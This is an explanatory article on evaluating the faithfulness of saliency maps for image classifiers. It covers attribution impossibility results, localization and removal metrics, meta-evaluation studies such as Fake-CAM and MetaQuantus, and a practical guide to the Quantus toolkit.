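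In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations for users who don't know which artefact to look for. They planted artefacts and confirmed that the networks relied on them. The explanations were ineffective for these users, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some maps also suggested that a network relied on an artefact when it did not.

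Planted artefacts are simpler than most real ones because they have a known position and a single form. A saliency method's failure to reveal them is therefore more worrying for ordinary classifiers. Successes carry over less well, because a method that marks a large printed watermark may not reveal that a network relies on the contrast setting of one hospital's scanner.

### What complete and linear maps cannot establish

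*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what a user can infer from one feature's score about how the output would respond to a small change in that feature. The limit applies to Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The user might want to know whether the output would rise or fall, or whether it depends on a watermark at all.

The theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness, as Integrated Gradients does, and are linear. Linear here means that if a function is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the small range of changes that the user asks about. The networks considered must be varied enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are.

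Functions of a single input illustrate the proof. If the input is $x = 1$ and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Function | Score | Output when $x$ rises slightly above 1 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | Rises | 1 |
| $\min(1,\; 2x)$ | 1 | Stays the same | 0 |
| $\min(1.5x,\; 2 - x)$ | 1 | Falls | −1 |

The score is the same for all three because it depends on what the function does at the baseline, far from the point of interest. The example extends to an image by linearity. If a network's output depends on only one pixel, that pixel must get the score it would get if it were the only input.

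Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses only the score to choose between two kinds of local behaviour. Its sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second kind when it is present, and its specificity is the chance of correctly keeping to the first. Both must hold for every network in the class. The theorem is

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip, with 0.5 for both, already achieves equality, so the user has no guarantee of doing better than guessing. The theorem does not show that every such inference about every network is wrong, and trained networks may be better behaved than the worst case.

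Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attribution methods predict the effect of changing a single feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did so on the three image datasets. The image results are weak evidence about whole highlighted regions, because each test covered only ten single pixels, and slightly changing one pixel seldom affects a classifier much. Integrated Gradients did comparatively well on the invented birds, where the test removed a whole part. Its scores divide up the change in output from a baseline, and removing a part is closer to that kind of change than slightly altering a pixel is.

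The theorem leaves several possibilities open. The gradient reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes. All these methods describe a linear model correctly. And a user with a definite question can put it to the network directly, by changing the feature many times and recording the output. If $L$ is the fastest rate at which the output can change, $\delta$ the range of the feature and $\varepsilon$ the smallest effect that matters, then $n$ random trials detect an effect with probability of at least

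$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. If the fraction is 0.1, 22 trials give a 90% chance of detection. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 evaluations for a sensitivity above 90%. This approach needs a suspect, so it doesn't replace the search for artefacts that nobody has thought of.

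### Scores that assume the classifier looks at the object

A localization score compares a map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls on the object. Another common score is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the outline. These scores take little compute because they need only one map per image and no altered images. But they measure faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the object, and whether it does is often what the user wants to find out.

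The image tests in *XAI-Units* show how localization scores can mislead. Lee and colleagues placed shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and trained convolutional networks to recognise them. When every object appeared equally often on every background, Integrated Gradients put 95% of its total attribution inside the object. When certain objects usually appeared on certain backgrounds, the share fell to 53%. Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to the networks having learned to use the background. If so, the maps were faithful to the networks despite their lower localization score.

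For a vision transformer, Integrated Gradients put only 68% of the attribution inside the object, even with balanced backgrounds. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer attends more freely to distant patches, but the map could also be wrong. The score can't show which explanation is right, because the transformer's weights came from training and nobody knows what evidence it used.

Localization scores also depend on the size and position of the object. If the object fills 40% of the image, a random point hits it 40% of the time. A map that always highlights the centre does well on photographs with centred subjects. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) notes that in medical images a map of where lesions typically occur can outscore maps from trained classifiers.

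### Controls for an ordinary classifier

Jaheen audited saliency maps of mammograms, where nobody had planted the evidence. Dense breast tissue and many cancers both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide the cancers. Jaheen tested whether maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, and used controls to help determine whether the image, the classifier or the saliency method was responsible for any difference. The audit covered 1,345 views with malignant lesions that radiologists had outlined. Jaheen trained three kinds of convolutional network to tell malignant from benign lesions, then computed Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion maps for patients who were not in the training data.

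Before any adjustment, Grad-CAM's highest point hit 58% of the lesions in non-dense breasts and 44% in dense ones. Chance does not explain the gap, since a random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts. To take account of lesion size, the audit also used a score called energy lift. If $M$ is the lesion's area, $B$ the breast's area and $E$ the share of the map's total inside the lesion, the score is approximately

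$$\lambda_E = \log_2 \frac{E / M}{(1 - E)/(B - M)}$$

If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and gets 10% of the map's total, the score is about 2.4 bits, meaning that a lesion pixel gets on average over five times as much as a pixel elsewhere in the breast. A uniform map scores 0 for a lesion of any size.

| Method | Gap in energy lift, unadjusted | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 |
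| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 |

A negative figure means worse maps in dense breasts. The adjustment accounts for differences such as lesion type and breast size. Most of its effect came from calcifications, clusters of tiny specks that were more common in dense breasts and scored 1.81 bits lower than solid masses. After adjustment, only occlusion still had a statistically significant gap, mainly because of one of the three kinds of network. When Jaheen let the adjustment differ between methods, no gap was significant.

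To see how much of the gap came from the images alone, Jaheen made a map without a classifier by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of each mammogram from a slightly blurred one, which marks small spots that stand out. This map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the lesions there were less conspicuous. All three unadjusted gaps were larger than 0.44 bits, but after correction for the number of tests, only occlusion's was significantly larger.

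Jaheen found no density gap in randomized networks, using Grad-CAM on all the classifiers and Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, so the gap depended on trained weights. A removal test with ROAD's interpolated fill gave positive symmetric relevance gains in 94 to 99% of views, so most maps marked pixels that affected the output.

The last control tested whether the classifiers used the lesion at all. Jaheen filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and recorded how far the malignancy score dropped, then subtracted the average drop from filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast to remove some of the effect of the fill itself. The classifiers relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, by 0.34 on the logit scale before adjustment and 0.24 after. A map that highlights the lesion less may therefore accurately reflect that the classifier used it less.

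If dense tissue hides masses and leaves mainly calcifications for radiologists to find, adjusting for lesion type removes part of the real effect of density. Adjusting only for factors that come before density's effects left Grad-CAM with a gap of −0.51 bits. The data come from one collection of scanned film, and every image shows a lesion that a radiologist had found, so cancers that dense tissue hid completely are missing.

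## Checking whether the scores themselves can be trusted

Removal tests, stability scores and localization scores often rank the same saliency methods differently, so a tester needs some evidence that a metric can be trusted before using it to choose a method.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have a similar problem, because they can't check a questionnaire's result against a person's true level of anxiety. They distinguish reliability, whether a test gives consistent results, from validity, whether it measures what it is supposed to. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. A scale that shows a different weight every minute can't be valid either, so reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it.

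Testing a faithfulness metric's validity directly would mean comparing its scores with the true saliency map, which is usually unknown. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Challenge of Unverifiability because, without a way to confirm that a map is correct, nobody can confirm its score. Reliability is easier to test because it only requires repeating the measurement under controlled changes.

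Classifiers with planted evidence can partly test whether a metric is valid, within the limits described in the last section. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried to generate images whose true maps followed from simple rules. They could do so only for very simple networks, and the results did not match those for more complex ones. A tester can more easily show that a metric is invalid for some purpose, by finding a useless map that scores well on it.

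### Whether images agree on the best method

Tomsett and colleagues trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and tested the metrics on all 10,000 test images. They compared four saliency methods (the gradient, gradient times input, Deep Taylor Decomposition and a form of SHAP) and added an edge detector as a control. The metrics were AOPC in both removal orders and a faithfulness correlation that replaces one pixel at a time. They filled removed pixels with either the mean colour or random colours.

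They treated each image as a judge that ranks the methods, and measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose three methods rank 1, 2, 3 on one image and 1, 3, 2 on another. The squared differences are 0, 1 and 1, so $D_o$ is their average, 0.67. $D_e$ is the average squared difference over all pairs of the six ranks, 1.6, so $\alpha = 1 - 0.67/1.6 = 0.58$. Complete agreement gives 1 and random rankings give about 0. With thousands of images, alpha calculated this way is almost the same as the average Spearman correlation between two images' rankings.

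The table shows alpha after 100 pixel removals for AOPC, about a tenth of each image.

| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean colour, methods only | Random colours, methods only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, though there is no strict limit. The highest value was 0.48, and it was that high partly because the edge detector ranked low on most images. The orders A, B, C, D, E and C, B, A, E, D have a correlation of 0.5, so the best method can differ between two images even at this level of agreement.

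Low alpha does not make a dataset average imprecise. The Spearman–Brown formula from testing theory estimates how closely the average rankings from two sets of $N$ images would agree:

$$\frac{N\alpha}{1 + (N-1)\alpha}$$

With an alpha of only 0.13 and 100 images in each set, the result is 0.94. Tomsett and colleagues also found very narrow confidence intervals for the average AOPC scores. The problem arises when someone uses the average to choose a method for the next image, such as a patient's scan. Some of the disagreement may also be real, since one method can explain a frog better and another a truck. Tomsett and colleagues did find that scores depended on the class, with frogs scoring better than other classes on MoRF but worse on LeRF.

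### When the edge detector wins

The averages also ranked the methods inconsistently. In MoRF order, gradient times input came first with mean-colour fill, but SHAP came first with random colours. In LeRF order, both fills gave the same ranking, but it was the reverse of the MoRF ranking. The edge detector and Deep Taylor Decomposition did best, followed by SHAP and then gradient times input.

An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour. Replacing those areas first removes little information from the image, so the classifier's output stays high. An edge map's good LeRF score can correctly reflect that it puts unimportant pixels last, but the score is not evidence that the map describes this classifier, because the edge detector never used the classifier.

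The signs of the pixel scores explain another part of the reversal. Gradient times input and SHAP give negative scores to pixels that count as evidence against the class, and LeRF removes the pixels with the most negative scores first. Both methods did worse than a random order across all images, but better than random on the 1,600 images that Tomsett and colleagues' network classified with a confidence of 0.8 or less. On most images the confidence was above 0.99, so the softmax score could barely rise when evidence against the class was removed.

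They also correlated the metrics across images, separately for each method. The correlation between MoRF and LeRF AOPC ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. A high AOPC is good in MoRF order and bad in LeRF order, so SHAP's 0.77 means that images where it scored well by one measure tended to be images where it scored badly by the other, unless one set of scores was reversed first. Fragile predictions would produce this pattern because they fall quickly whichever pixels are perturbed first, so these correlations may reflect the images more than the maps.

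Tomsett and colleagues caution that they studied only one network and one task. Their results show that these metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. They recommend that others run the same checks on their own data and networks.

### More consistent rankings from image mosaics

In a later study, *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) found better agreement using a metric that removes nothing from the image. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from the target class and two from other classes. Their main metric, precision, is the share of a map's positive scores that falls on the two target photographs. They compared eight methods on VGG-11 and ResNet-50.

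On ResNet-50, alpha was 0.71 for 10,000 mosaics from all ImageNet classes and 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars, which are easy to tell apart. On VGG-11, it stayed below 0.6. One possible reason for the improvement over the 2019 results is that precision is computed without filling in removed pixels, but the networks, methods and images also differed.

High agreement did not settle which method was best. For methods with negative scores, Fresz and colleagues also calculated measures such as specificity, the share of scores on the non-target photographs that are negative. The measures usually ranked the methods differently. A map with a single highlighted pixel would be nearly useless, but Fresz and colleagues point out that it could get perfect and consistent scores if the pixel lies on a target photograph.

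Another way to raise alpha is to train the classifier differently, as *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes. This may help compare methods in general, but it replaces the classifier whose decisions the user wanted to understand.

### Small and large disturbances

Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus, a tool that tests metrics by disturbing the image or the network. A disturbance counts as minor if the predicted label stays the same and as disruptive if it changes. For example, the tool multiplies the network's weights by random factors with a standard deviation of 0.001 for a minor disturbance and 2.0 for a disruptive one. A good metric's scores should barely change under minor disturbances and change greatly under disruptive ones.

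MetaQuantus rates a metric by averaging four numbers between 0 and 1. Two come from a statistical test of whether the metric's scores changed, where the p-value should be high after a minor disturbance and low after a disruptive one. The third is the share of methods that keep their rank after a minor disturbance. The fourth is the share of cases in which the metric gave a worse score after a disruptive disturbance.

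The table shows some of the ImageNet results, which used three saliency methods. The middle columns come from tests that disturbed the weights, and the last column also includes tests that disturbed the image. The bottom row gives the average score that a metric returning random numbers would get.

| Metric | Methods keeping their rank, minor | Better score before, disruptive | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
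| Pixel flipping | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Randomization test | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Pointing game | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Random numbers (expected) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Faithfulness correlation scores were barely distinguishable from random numbers, which is consistent with the metric's low alpha in the 2019 study. Anyone using it should at least draw many more sets of pixels and check that the result stabilizes.

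The other low figures are harder to interpret. Maps almost always scored as more stable on max-sensitivity after the weights were badly damaged. They may really have been more stable, because a damaged network can respond less to small changes in the image. The pointing game returns only a hit or a miss, so many comparisons end in a tie, and ties count against it. A faithful saliency method can also produce a faithful map of a damaged network, and then its faithfulness score need not drop.

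The p-values after minor disturbances are not much help either. P-values average about 0.5 when a disturbance has no systematic effect, and most of the published averages are close to that. The rank column is therefore better evidence of tolerance to noise than the overall score.

### A nearly uniform map with almost perfect scores

Researchers who work on Grad-CAM and its relatives often report Average Drop and Average Increase, which *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists among the common metrics for such maps. Both multiply the image by the saliency map, so that low-scoring pixels go dark, and show the result to the classifier. If $y_i$ is the confidence in the class for the full image $i$ and $o_i$ the confidence for the darkened one, then over $N$ images

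$$\text{AD} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\; y_i - o_i)}{y_i}, \qquad \text{AI} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[o_i > y_i]$$

A low Average Drop and a high Average Increase are supposed to indicate a good map. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) used both metrics to compare its method with Grad-CAM. In its example, a confidence that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 has dropped by 50%.

Neither metric penalizes a map for highlighting too much. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, exploited this with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except at the top left, where it is 0. Multiplying an image by this map leaves the image almost unchanged, so confidence hardly drops. Such a small change raises confidence about as often as it lowers it, so Average Increase is near 50%.

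The table gives results for VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Score-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each grid of learned features by how much the network's confidence rises when its input is the image masked by that grid.

| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
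| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |

Fake-CAM had the best Average Drop on all six networks. Poppi and colleagues state that it also had the best Average Increase on all six, but in their results Score-CAM beat it on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. Fake-CAM scored poorly on Deletion for every network, but not always on Insertion, where it scored well above Grad-CAM on VGG-16.

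They proposed a combined score, ADCC, which is the harmonic mean of one minus the Average Drop, one minus the map's complexity (how much of the image it highlights), and the map's coherency (how little it changes when recomputed on the darkened image). A harmonic mean is close to zero if any part is. Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, which makes one minus its complexity almost zero, so its ADCC is only 0.01%. But a different fake map, such as a fixed blob in the centre of every image, could still score well. Its coherency would be perfect, and if its complexity were 0.25 and its Average Drop 30%, its ADCC would be 80%, just below Score-CAM's 82% on VGG-16 and above every other method tested there.

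The weakness still matters in current work. In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report Average Drop and Average Increase for classifiers that first predict concepts such as "horn" and then a class. They prefer Average Gain, which measures how much confidence rises, because it detects Fake-CAM. In their class-level results, an older classifier built on ResNet-50 had an Average Drop of 0.63%, an Average Increase of 46% and an Average Gain of only 0.65%. One would expect similar scores from a nearly uniform map. Their own classifier had a worse Average Drop, 3.68%, but a much better Average Gain, 13.58%. These scores come from different classifiers, so the differences do not reflect the maps alone.

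### Twenty metrics at once

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger comparison of 17 saliency methods, using 20 metrics on photographs, medical scans, satellite images and three-dimensional data. Eleven of the metrics were meant to measure faithfulness, six stability and three complexity. The study used nine datasets and three types of network for each kind of data, which gave 7,560 combinations, about 327,000 maps and 378,000 scores.

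They tested whether the ranks that different metrics gave a method varied less than random ranks would. For images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases on three methods related to SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases on occlusion, gradient times input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT. Chance alone would produce agreement in about 10% of cases at the threshold used. The amount of disagreement depended little on the network or dataset.

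The same results could be used to argue for or against a method, depending on which metrics are selected. For example, one method for vision transformers combines attention with layer-wise relevance. On images, it ranked first of 17 on pixel flipping, on a similar test with larger regions and on ROAD, but 16th or 17th on three other faithfulness metrics, including faithfulness correlation. The standard deviation of its eleven ranks is 6.0, compared with about 4.9 for ranks drawn at random.

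Agreement between metrics can be misleading too. The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly and rated Grad-CAM-type maps as more complex than most, although these maps look simple and compact. Klein and colleagues think this happens because the metrics treat every pixel separately and don't account for whether the highlighted pixels form one region. If so, the metrics are reliable but do not measure what people mean by a complex map.

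No method ranked high on everything. Expected Gradients, a form of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines taken from real data, was the most consistent on faithfulness and stability. Rankings mostly carried over between datasets and networks of a similar kind. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) used eight datasets with images of different sizes and found that results on one dataset do not necessarily apply to another. The two findings are compatible if similar data give similar rankings, but a ranking from small images of digits may not hold for large photographs.

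### Comparing a map with its own inverse

Earlier tests compared a map's score with that of a random ranking. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, instead reverse the map, so that the pixel with the highest score gets the lowest and so on. Scores of $(0.1, -0.1, 9.0, 4.0)$ become $(4.0, 9.0, -0.1, 0.1)$. The quality gap estimate (QGE) is the metric's value for the original map $e$ minus its value for the inverse:

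$$\text{QGE} = q(e) - q(e^{\text{inv}})$$

For a removal test with a fixed fill, reversing the map turns MoRF order into LeRF order, so QGE gives the same result as the symmetric relevance gain. QGE has the advantage of also working with other metrics, such as localization scores.

To test QGE, Eiras-Franco and colleagues used a small table of data with ten features and scored all 3,628,800 possible rankings of them. QGE kept about 85% of pairs of rankings in the same order as the original metric. Subtracting the average score of random rankings did as well only when the average included more than six random draws. However, this comparison used new random rankings for each map. If a tester subtracts the same random average from every map of an image, the order of the maps cannot change, so QGE offers less benefit to anyone who already does this than the comparison suggests.

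On Fashion-MNIST, using the inverse ranking instead of a single random one raised pixel flipping's MetaQuantus score from 0.58 to 0.80. Two localization scores hardly changed. Faithfulness correlation gained almost nothing in the ranking tests. Eiras-Franco and colleagues attribute this to its variation from run to run, which subtracting one score from another does not remove.

### Poor metrics or different properties

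Two common explanations for low agreement between metrics are that the metrics are poor and that they measure different properties, in which case they should not agree.

Gevaert and colleagues support the second explanation. They compared 13 metrics and noted which part of a map each one uses. Their MoRF deletion test removes at most 15% of the pixels, so it tests only the top of the ranking. The LeRF version tests only the bottom, while infidelity and faithfulness correlation use scores from the whole map. A map can be accurate at the top and poor at the bottom, in which case the two deletion tests should disagree. Shanklin and colleagues explained conflicts between removal scores in the same way.

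But noise also lowers correlations, so a low correlation does not by itself show that two metrics measure different things. If one metric's scores correlate at 0.4 between repeated runs and the other's at 0.9, the highest correlation to expect between the two metrics is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.6$, even if they measure the same property. Tomsett and colleagues did not test repeatability, reasoning that the network and the saliency methods were fixed. Their random colours and randomly chosen pixels could still vary between runs, so noise may account for part of the disagreement they found.

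Both explanations therefore hold, but for different metrics. Faithfulness correlation, as researchers usually run it, is too noisy to support claims about different properties. The reversal between MoRF and LeRF is a real difference, since the averages were precise and uniform areas in the images explain much of it. Average Drop consistently measures whether the darkened image keeps its class. It is a poor metric only when used to measure faithfulness without limiting how much of the image the map may highlight.

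### Combining metrics without choosing the flattering one

Anyone who tries enough metrics will find one that favours a preferred method. If 11 unrelated metrics ranked 17 equally good methods at random, a given method would have a 49% chance, $1 - (16/17)^{11}$, of coming first on at least one metric. The tester should therefore choose the metrics, fills and number of removals according to the claim the map has to support, and write them down before computing any scores.

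The tester can then decide which of these metrics to discard by scoring control maps that take almost no time to compute, namely a random map, an edge detector and a uniform map with one pixel missing. If one of them beats the real methods on a metric, that metric cannot serve as evidence of faithfulness on its own. The tester should also run any metric that involves chance twice. If the two runs rank the methods differently, the tester should drop the metric or increase its number of samples. The tester must make these decisions before looking at which method benefits.

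The remaining scores have different units, and some have no upper limit, so averaging them directly lets a metric with extreme values dominate. For each metric, Klein and colleagues take a method's median score over images for each combination of network and dataset, average these medians, and rank the methods by the result. They then report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks. A method ranked 4, 5, 5 and 6 has the same mean rank as one ranked 1, 1, 2 and 16, but the first is a safer choice for someone unsure which metric to trust.

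Ranks also hide how large the differences between scores are, so the original scores and their uncertainty should appear beside them. Using near-duplicate metrics counts the same evidence several times. In Klein and colleagues' results for three-dimensional scans, three faithfulness metrics ranked the 17 methods identically. Most of those ranks follow the order in which the methods are listed, so the underlying scores may have been tied. A tester can avoid double counting by first combining closely related metrics into one rank.

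Testers should score faithfulness, stability and complexity separately, because high stability does not make up for low faithfulness. If different methods score best on different properties, the tester should publish the results for every planned metric, including the unfavourable ones, and choose the method that scores best on the property that matters for the decision.

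## What the toolkits contain and how an evaluation runs in them

Several open-source packages supply code for computing saliency maps, altering images or model weights, and collecting scores. They differ in which of these tasks they support, and all leave the tester some choices that can change the result.

### Libraries and benchmarks

Some packages mainly compute maps. iNNvestigate does this for networks built in TensorFlow, and Captum, Zennit and pytorch-grad-cam do it for networks built in PyTorch. TensorFlow and PyTorch are software frameworks for training neural networks. Captum covers a wide range of methods, while Zennit specializes in LRP and pytorch-grad-cam in Grad-CAM and its relatives.

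Quantus is a library for scoring maps. Benchmarks also fix the data and the classifiers, so that everyone tests a method on the same problem. OpenXAI does this for tabular data, M4 for images and text, and XAI-Units for networks whose correct attribution scores are known.

| Package | Framework | Computes maps | Scores maps | Supplies data and classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNNvestigate | TensorFlow | Yes | No | No |
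| Zennit | PyTorch | Yes, mainly LRP | No | No |
| pytorch-grad-cam | PyTorch | Yes, mainly Grad-CAM and relatives | A few metrics | No |
| Captum | PyTorch | Yes, many methods | Infidelity and max-sensitivity | No |
| Xplique | Mainly TensorFlow | Yes | Several metrics, including a randomization test | No |
| Quantus | PyTorch and TensorFlow | Through other libraries | 37 metrics | Small samples for tutorials |
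| OpenXAI | PyTorch | Yes | Yes | Tabular data |
| M4 | PaddlePaddle | Yes | Faithfulness only | Images and text |
| XAI-Units | PyTorch | Through other libraries | Yes | Generated data and hand-set networks |

Judging the saliency maps of an existing classifier requires a library that computes the maps and one that scores them. A benchmark's rankings may not apply to that classifier, because the benchmark tests methods on its own classifiers and earlier results showed that rankings can change from one network to another.

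### What Quantus contains

Researchers at TU Berlin, the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and two other German institutions built Quantus to replace improvised evaluation procedures with shared code. In the *Quantus* paper, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers kept inventing their own tests, with different settings and preprocessing, which made results hard to compare. Hedström and colleagues also counted the metrics in other libraries and found two each in Captum and AIX360, one in TorchRay, and none in iNNvestigate or Zennit. They did not include Xplique in the count.

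The 2023 paper advertises more than 30 metrics, although its own comparison lists 27. Quantus' *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*, the project's page on the Python package index PyPI, advertises more than 35 and lists 37. They fall into six groups:

| Group | What it tests | 2023 comparison | Current list | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether higher-scoring pixels affect the output more | 9 | 12 | Pixel flipping, infidelity, ROAD |
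| Robustness | Whether the map is stable under small image changes | 4 | 8 | Max-sensitivity, relative output stability |
| Localization | Whether the map falls on a marked region | 6 | 7 | Pointing game |
| Complexity | Whether a few pixels carry most of the score | 3 | 3 | Sparseness, entropy |
| Randomization | Whether the map changes with the weights or the target class | 2 | 4 | The original, smooth and efficient randomization tests |
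| Axiomatic | Whether the map obeys a stated rule | 3 | 3 | Completeness, invariance to a constant shift |

Quantus uses the word "sensitivity" in two opposite senses. It is another name for the randomization group, where a map should change, but it also appears in "max-sensitivity", where a map should not change.

Some of the 37 metrics measure nearly the same property. Pixel flipping, region perturbation, selectivity and IROF all remove the highest-scoring parts of an image and track the output. Two localization metrics, attribution localization and relevance mass accuracy, have practically the same description, the share of positive scores that falls inside the object. Averaging the results of all 37 therefore counts some evidence several times.

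Quantus can evaluate maps from any source, supplied either as arrays of numbers or through a function that computes them. The built-in function `quantus.explain` computes maps by calling Captum, Zennit or tf-explain (a TensorFlow library). Quantus' *Getting Started* warns that this function doesn't offer every method in those libraries, so a user may have to write a short function for a newer method.

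### Releases and licence

Quantus first appeared on PyPI in December 2021. Version 0.5.0 added the two repaired randomization tests. Version 0.6.0 followed in July 2025 and was still the latest release in October 2026. Its main change, according to *Recent Releases of quantus* on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source packages, was batch processing of images for five metrics, including pixel flipping and faithfulness correlation. According to the project's PyPI page, existing faithfulness metrics run 12 times as fast.

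The developers compared the new batch code with the old code over 30 random runs per sample. For metrics that involve chance, statistical tests found no clear difference in more than 90% of cases. The tests could have missed small differences, however, so anyone continuing a study that began on an older version should recompute a few of the old scores before combining them with new ones.

Quantus was actively maintained around its last release. Ecosyste.ms recorded 13 code changes in the 90 days before 11 August 2025, and 54 open issues later that month. The release supports Python 3.8 and later, but its installation notes list compatible PyTorch and TensorFlow versions only for Python 3.8 to 3.11, so a project on a newer Python may need a separate environment for the evaluation. PyPI lists the licence as GPLv3, while Ecosyste.ms's automatic check classed the repository's licence as "other".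 The GPL places conditions on distribution, so a company that wants to ship Quantus inside a product should read the licence files.

### Loading a classifier and computing two sets of maps

The following pseudocode, modelled on Quantus, compares gradient maps with Integrated Gradients maps on one removal test, one stability test and one randomization test.

```
images, classes = a batch of images, the class to explain for each

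maps["Saliency"]            = explain(model, images, classes, "Saliency")
maps["IntegratedGradients"] = explain(model, images, classes, "IntegratedGradients")

removal       = PixelFlipping(perturb_baseline="mean", features_in_step=224)
stability     = MaxSensitivity(nr_samples=200, lower_bound=0.2,
                               return_nan_when_prediction_changes=True)
randomization = cascading randomization, starting at the last layer

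for each test and each method:
    scores = test(model, images, classes, maps[method],
                  explain_func=explain, method=method)
```

The libraries use "Saliency" to mean the plain gradient. In the documentation, the images are `x_batch`, the classes are `y_batch` and the maps are `a_batch`. All three are plain numerical arrays, so a user can pass the same ones to every test.

The most important choice when loading the data is `y_batch`, which has no default. The documentation's examples fill it with the dataset's labels, so when the classifier mislabels an image, the maps and the removal test concern the correct class rather than the predicted one. To explain the classifier's actual decisions, a tester should pass the predicted classes instead.

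The main choice in computing the maps is how to handle signs and colour channels. The example on the PyPI page takes absolute values for the gradient maps but keeps the signs in the Integrated Gradients maps. It then sums each map over its colour channels, which changes nothing for the example's greyscale digits but would merge the three channels of a colour photograph. The sign settings may be reasonable for each method, but comparing the two sets of maps also compares two ways of handling signs. Running Integrated Gradients with and without absolute values shows how much the sign setting matters.

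The maps passed to a test should also follow the same conventions as the function passed with them. A stability test uses that function to compute new maps for the altered images, then compares them with the originals. If an original map kept its signs but the function takes absolute values, the two maps will differ even when the image hasn't changed. Passing no maps avoids this, because Quantus then computes the originals with the same function.

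### Setting up the removal test

Pixel flipping is the simplest removal test in Quantus. The setting most likely to change its result is `perturb_baseline`, the value that replaces removed pixels, which is black by default. The alternatives are white, the mean and two kinds of random value. To interpolate from neighbouring pixels instead, the user needs the separate ROAD metric or a custom function. If the images are already preprocessed, the tester should check which number Quantus uses for "black".

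`features_in_step` sets the number of pixels removed at each step and defaults to 1. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so the default requires about 50,000 predictions per image. Removing 224 pixels at a time reduces this to 224 predictions.

Other metrics have different defaults:

| Metric | Default fill or change | Default amount | Rescales the map by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | Black | 1 pixel per step | Yes |
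| Region perturbation | Black | 100 patches of 8 by 8 pixels | Yes |
| IROF | Mean | Segments of the image | Yes |
| ROAD | Interpolation with noise of 0.01 | Several percentages of the pixels | Yes |
| Faithfulness correlation | Black | 100 random sets of 224 pixels | Yes |
| Infidelity | Black | 10 random changes | No |

If pixel flipping and IROF disagree when run with their default settings in Quantus, the cause may be the different values they use to fill in removed pixels rather than how they divide up the image. A tester can rule this out by setting the same fill value in both.

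Rescaling each map by its maximum doesn't affect pixel flipping, because the pixels stay in the same order. It would distort the infidelity score, so Quantus leaves rescaling off for that metric.

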